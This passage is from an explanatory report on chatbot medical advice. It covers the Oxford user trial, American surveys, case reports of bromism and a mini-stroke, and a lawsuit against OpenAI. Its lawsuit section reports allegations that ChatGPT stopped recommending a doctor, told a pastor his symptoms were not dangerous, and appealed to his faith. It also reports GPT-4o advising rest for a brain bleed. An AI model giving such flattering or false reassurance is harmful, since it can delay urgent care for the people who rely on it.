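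Participants with a chatbot were significantly worse than the control group at naming relevant conditions, although the abstract describes both results as no better than the control group's. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) were 1.76 times as high, which implies a success rate of up to about 48%. No chatbot group differed significantly from the control group in choosing the level of care. Participants in all four groups tended to choose care that was less urgent than the patient needed.

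Most people in the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually that of the National Health Service (NHS). The trial therefore compares chatbots with ordinary online research, not with a doctor or with no information. On their web page about the trial, Bean and colleagues conclude that people are "better off using online searches or our own judgment". The results support this conclusion for naming conditions but not for choosing the level of care, where the chatbots made no clear difference.

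Choosing the right level of care probably matters more to a patient than identifying the cause. Someone who goes to the emergency department with a dangerous headache will get help even if she has guessed the wrong cause. The models by themselves were mediocre at choosing the level of care, so a participant who gave a model every detail and followed its advice would still have been wrong in about 44% of cases.

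### Where the conversations failed

Bean and colleagues searched the conversations for the conditions on the doctors' list, to find out whether the models had mentioned them:

| | Named a relevant condition when given the full case | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right level of care when given the full case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
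| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

The models named a relevant condition much less often when they depended on a participant's description. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 the participant's first message left out important information. The participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. One person whose case was gallstones never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

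Two participants given the case of a subarachnoid hemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain, described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. Only the second had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, an important warning sign. Bean and colleagues present this as an example of inconsistent answers to similar messages, but the first conversation also failed because the participant left out the sudden onset, which a doctor would have asked about.

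The models made some of the mistakes themselves. In two conversations, a model first gave a correct answer, then added wrong ones as the participant supplied more details. In another, a model recommended that someone in the UK call a partial American phone number and the Australian emergency number.

The model mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, but fewer than 34.5% of participants' final answers included one. So in at least about half of the conversations where the model mentioned a relevant condition, the participant did not list it.

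Participants had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were on the doctors' list. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, hardly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

### Was this overtrust?

Much of this failure has causes other than overtrust, and part of it is closer to undertrust. A participant who never mentions that her headache came on suddenly doesn't get the correct advice, however much she trusts the chatbot. A participant who gets the right suggestion and drops it has relied on the chatbot too little, at least on that point. If the only problem were that participants believed whatever the chatbot told them, they would have repeated its correct suggestions along with the wrong ones.

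Participants also showed signs of overtrust. One explained a choice by writing that "the AI seemed pretty confident". GPT-4o had not helped people make better choices, but after the experiment those who had used it were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models to friends or family for medical purposes. The other two models had no such effect.

Participants in both the trial and the MIT study had difficulty telling good suggestions from bad ones. People who can't do this will sometimes accept a wrong answer or discard a right one. The MIT study could clearly show only the first mistake, because its participants read one finished answer at a time and had no alternatives to choose from.

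The trial also has limits. Its participants were not ill, so they lacked a real patient's fear and motivation, and they earned £2.25 for taking part. The models date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but say it is unclear whether people using them would do better.

Tests without real users poorly predicted how people would do with the same models. On medical licensing exam questions about the same conditions, models sometimes scored above 80% on topics where fewer than 20% of participants using them succeeded. The researchers also had GPT-4o play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did, and they struggled with different cases. Low error rates in tests without human users, such as those reported for some chatbots in 2026, therefore don't guarantee good decisions at home.

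### How many people act on the answers?

OpenAI says more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about health, the American public radio network NPR reported in March 2026. Two large American surveys asked people what they did with the answers.

The health policy research organization KFF (2026) surveyed 1,343 adults in February and March 2026. In the past year, 32% had used AI for health information or advice, compared with 80% who had asked a health professional. Sixteen percent of all adults had used AI to help decide whether to seek medical care for a physical problem. Of those who had asked AI about their physical health, 58% later followed up with a doctor or other provider, and 42% of those who had asked about their mental health saw a mental health professional.

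About one in five adults under 30 had asked AI about their physical health and not followed up with a doctor, roughly twice the share among older adults. Among users under 30, 38% said a major reason for using AI was that they had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment, compared with 6% of users aged 50 and older.

The other survey, by the polling company Gallup and the nonprofit West Health, covered more than 5,500 adults between October and December 2025, according to HealthDay (2026). One in four had used AI for health information or advice, which equates to more than 66 million people, according to West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026). More than half of the recent users looked things up before or after an appointment to supplement their ordinary care.

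Fourteen percent of recent users had skipped a visit to a provider in the past 30 days because of what AI told them. Gallup projects this to 14 million American adults, but the percentage is safer to quote than the total, because 14% of the 66 million recent users is only about 9 million. Still, 84% of recent users saw a provider, according to Eurasia Review's *Millions Of Americans Now Consult AI*, a reprint of the press release.

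Skipping a doctor's visit can be a good decision, so a count of skipped visits doesn't show how often chatbot advice led people to make a bad one. PBS describes an assistant principal named Wilson, who sometimes works 70 hours a week and uses ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot to decide whether an ailment is worth taking time off for. If the chatbot correctly tells her that a cold will pass, she saves a morning and the doctor has a free appointment, but she may lose much more if it is wrong about something serious.

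The surveys can't separate these cases, because nobody examined the respondents or read their conversations. The question in West Health-Gallup's *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)* is whether people stayed away from a provider they "otherwise would have seen", so respondents have to guess what they would have done without the chatbot. Some may blame or credit AI for a decision they had already partly made. The survey also can't count people who followed bad advice and never found out it was bad.

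For some users, the alternative to the chatbot was no care. Among the recent users in the Gallup survey, 27% had turned to AI partly because they didn't want to pay for a doctor's visit, and 14% partly because they couldn't afford one. A mediocre answer may be better than nothing for someone who won't see a doctor, but a wrong answer is more dangerous because no doctor will correct it.

In KFF's March poll, 69% of people who had used AI for physical health information trusted it at least a fair amount to provide reliable health information, compared with 18% of those who had not. People who distrust chatbots have less reason to try one, so the gap doesn't show that using a chatbot creates trust. In a later poll, KFF found that most people who get health information from AI or social media are confident that they can tell true information from false, but the MIT and Oxford results give little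 support to that confidence.

### Documented cases of harm

Case reports, in which doctors describe a single patient, contain details that surveys lack. They also tend to be more complicated than the headlines based on them.

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbor was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating, and after he tried to escape, the hospital held him involuntarily. After improving, he said he had read about the dangers of table salt (sodium chloride) and wanted to remove chloride from his diet. For three months he had replaced the salt with sodium bromide, which he bought online after consulting ChatGPT. His blood bromide level was more than 200 times the normal upper limit. He spent three weeks in the hospital and was stable two weeks after he left.

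News reports usually say that ChatGPT told him to eat bromide. VICE, for example, wrote that it "told him to replace table salt with sodium bromide". His doctors don't claim this, because they never saw the conversation. According to their report, he had read in ChatGPT that bromide can replace chloride, "though likely for other purposes, such as cleaning". When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what chloride can be replaced with, its answer included bromide and a remark that context matters, but no specific health warning or question about why they wanted to know. Psychiatric Times' *Bromine and Bromism* (2025) says that the *New York Post* sensationalized the case. When a reporter asked about the case, an OpenAI spokesperson referred her to the company's terms of service, according to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT*.

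The second case comes from Switzerland. *Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT* (Saenger, Hunger and colleagues, 2024) describes a 63-year-old man who started seeing double after a procedure to treat an irregular heartbeat. The specialist who had performed the procedure considered the double vision a harmless after-effect, but told him to see a general practitioner or go to the emergency department if it happened again. When it did, he asked ChatGPT 3.5 instead. He already suspected a stroke and hoped for a milder explanation that would save him the trip.

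He asked ChatGPT whether visual disturbances were possible after the procedure. It answered that they were, that they were usually temporary, and that he should tell his doctor about them. Relieved, he stayed at home. About 24 hours later he had a third episode and called an ambulance. The hospital diagnosed a transient ischemic attack, often called a mini-stroke, in which the blood supply to part of the brain is briefly blocked. He went home two days later with no lasting damage.

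Saenger and colleagues then asked ChatGPT whether the same symptoms could be a stroke. This time it said they could and that the patient should not delay seeking care. The patient had worded his own question in a way that invited reassurance, and he ignored both the specialist's instruction and ChatGPT's advice to inform his doctor. He later called the doctors' explanation "partly incomprehensible" and the chatbot's answer "valuable, precise and understandable". His remarks fit the MIT study, whose participants gave the AI answers higher ratings for understanding, but they are only one example.

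In both cases, ChatGPT's answer may have been more or less accurate for the question the user asked. Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, and people can have trouble with their vision after that heart procedure. A physician grading these answers for accuracy, as physicians did in the MIT study, might have passed them. The answers were dangerous because of what the user intended to do or hoped to hear.

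In the third case, according to VICE, a Moroccan man asked ChatGPT about a growth near his anus, and it mentioned hemorrhoids and a procedure in which a rubber band cuts off their blood supply. He tried this on himself with a thread and ended up in the hospital in severe pain. The growth was a genital wart three centimeters across. Other press accounts often describe it as a hemorrhoid that he treated with rubber bands. VICE names the medical journals behind the bromide and mini-stroke cases but cites no journal for this one, so it is weaker evidence than the other two.

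### The lawsuit against OpenAI

Scott Winters, the 55-year-old Florida pastor mentioned by the MIT AgeLab, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco County Superior Court on 22 July 2026, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026). The suit is reportedly the first to claim that a general-purpose chatbot gave harmful medical advice, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice*.

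Winters alleges that he asked ChatGPT about dizzy spells that had once forced him to stop mid-sermon. Small (2026), in *A Florida Pastor Is Suing OpenAI*, reports that over time the chatbot stopped recommending a doctor and told him his symptoms were "not something dangerous". It allegedly also appealed to his faith, telling him "God did not design your body to endlessly fail". He spent weeks in a recliner before he went into intensive care in July 2025 with a blood clot in his lungs.

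OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and should never replace medical care, diagnosis or treatment, according to MDLinx's *Pastor says ChatGPT’s medical advice nearly killed him* (2026). In that reply, he neither confirmed nor disputed what ChatGPT wrote to Winters.

These are one side's claims in a legal dispute. If they are accurate, the case resembles overtrust more than the Oxford conversations do, because Winters would have believed repeated wrong reassurance over the advice of people around him. It would also differ from the MIT study, because participants there read single answers to strangers' questions, while Winters describes weeks of conversation with a chatbot that adapted its replies to him.

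### What cases can and can't establish

A single well-documented case proves that something can happen, but not how often, because a rate requires both the number of people harmed and the number who asked a chatbot for advice. Doctors publish cases that are unusual or instructive, and reporters pick the most dramatic of those. A case report wouldn't be written about a patient who got a stomach ache after taking slightly too much of a painkiller on a chatbot's advice. Published cases may therefore be a tiny fraction of all the harm, but they could also make a very rare event seem common.

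It is also hard to know what would have happened without the chatbot. The man with bromide poisoning was already running what his doctors call a "personal experiment", and his diet was so restrictive that he lacked several vitamins. He might have found another dangerous substitute through a search engine. A specialist had already told the Swiss patient that his first episode was harmless.

### Evidence of benefit

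The evidence that chatbots help patients has the same weaknesses. In the Gallup survey, 22% of recent users believed AI had helped them identify a health concern sooner, according to FOX 29's *AI shaping our health care decisions*. That is more than the 14% who had skipped a visit because of AI. If even some of the 22% were right, chatbots have prompted many people to seek care they needed. But respondents judged this for themselves, and nobody checked whether the concern was real or whether finding it earlier changed anything.

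Another 19% thought AI had enabled them to skip a medical test, which could be a benefit or a harm depending on the test.

Individual success stories exist too. Bean and colleagues cite a newspaper report that ChatGPT explained a child's chronic pain after 17 doctors had failed to. Such stories are reported as selectively as the stories of harm, since a wrong guess would not have made the news.

Some doctors who know the risks still think the benefits outweigh them. Adam Rodman, an internist and AI researcher at Harvard Medical School, considers online health resources such as chatbots a net good when people use them appropriately, according to Harvard Gazette's *Should you ask ChatGPT for medical advice?* (2026). For instance, a chatbot can explain a test result that arrives days before the appointment, and 28% of the AI users in KFF's poll gave this as a major reason for using one. This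 is also much safer than using a chatbot to decide whether to call an ambulance, because a doctor will soon discuss the result.

The Oxford trial is the only evidence here with a control group, and it found no benefit from chatbots for either of its two questions. It didn't test how well chatbots explain lab results or drug side effects, which many people use them for, and it couldn't measure health benefits because its patients were fictional.

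### From a wrong answer to an injury

For bad advice to injure someone who trusts it, four things have to happen. The answer has to be wrong, the reader has to miss the error, the reader has to follow the advice, and following it has to cause harm. The probability of the whole chain is the product of four probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

P(injury) = P(wrong) × P(missed) × P(followed) × P(harm)

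The following example shows how this works for 10,000 people who each ask a chatbot one health question. It is an illustration, not an estimate:

| Step | Assumed share | Where the number comes from | People remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer has a serious error | 5% | Between the 3% and 10% found for three chatbots in July 2026 | 500 |
| The reader misses it | 87% | Low-accuracy answers that MIT participants judged valid | 435 |
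| The reader follows the advice | 50% | A guess | about 218 |
| Following it causes harm | 2% | A guess | about 4 |

Under these assumptions, 500 of every 10,000 people get a seriously wrong answer, but about four of them are harmed. The number harmed changes in proportion to each assumption. It would be about three with an error rate of 3% and about nine with a rate of 10%. If readers missed only 42% of the errors, as in Denecke and Gabarron's survey, it would be about two.

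The third step is less certain. The MIT participants only rated how willing they would be to follow the advice. The Gallup survey asked about real decisions, but only about skipped visits, and it didn't separate good advice from bad. Half is therefore a guess, though the true share can be at most twice that.

The last step, how often following seriously wrong advice causes harm, is the least known. The example would give fewer than one injury per 10,000 people if 0.2% of those who followed such advice came to harm, and more than 40 if 20% did. No study in this area has followed people who acted on a chatbot's wrong advice and counted how many it hurt, so the closest thing to a figure is expert opinion. Nicholas Tiller, who tested five chatbots with questions meant to strain them, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that following the worst answers "would more than likely cause somebody harm".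 That would put the chance of harm above 50% for those answers, but he judged them without observing patients who had followed them.

Because so many people use chatbots, this uncertainty is too large to justify either alarm or reassurance. If each of the 40 million daily users in OpenAI's figure asked one question, the example would give between about 1,700 and about 174,000 injuries a day, depending only on whether the last step is 0.2% or 20%.

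The steps are also not independent. "Ignore your heartburn" is easier to reject than a gentle suggestion to rest, and a wrong answer about chest pain can do far more damage than one about a sprained finger. Multiplying averages hides the possibility that a few plausible, easy-to-follow errors about serious symptoms cause most of the harm.

The chain also leaves out the main failure in the Oxford trial, where people made bad decisions although the model could give the right answer or had even mentioned it. Those people would not appear among the 500 with a wrong answer, yet some real patients in their position would delay urgent care. The chain also attributes all harm that follows bad advice to the chatbot, although the Oxford control group made about as many wrong choices about care without one. To measure how much harm chatbots add or prevent, researchers would have to compare the health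 of people who used one with that of similar people who didn't.
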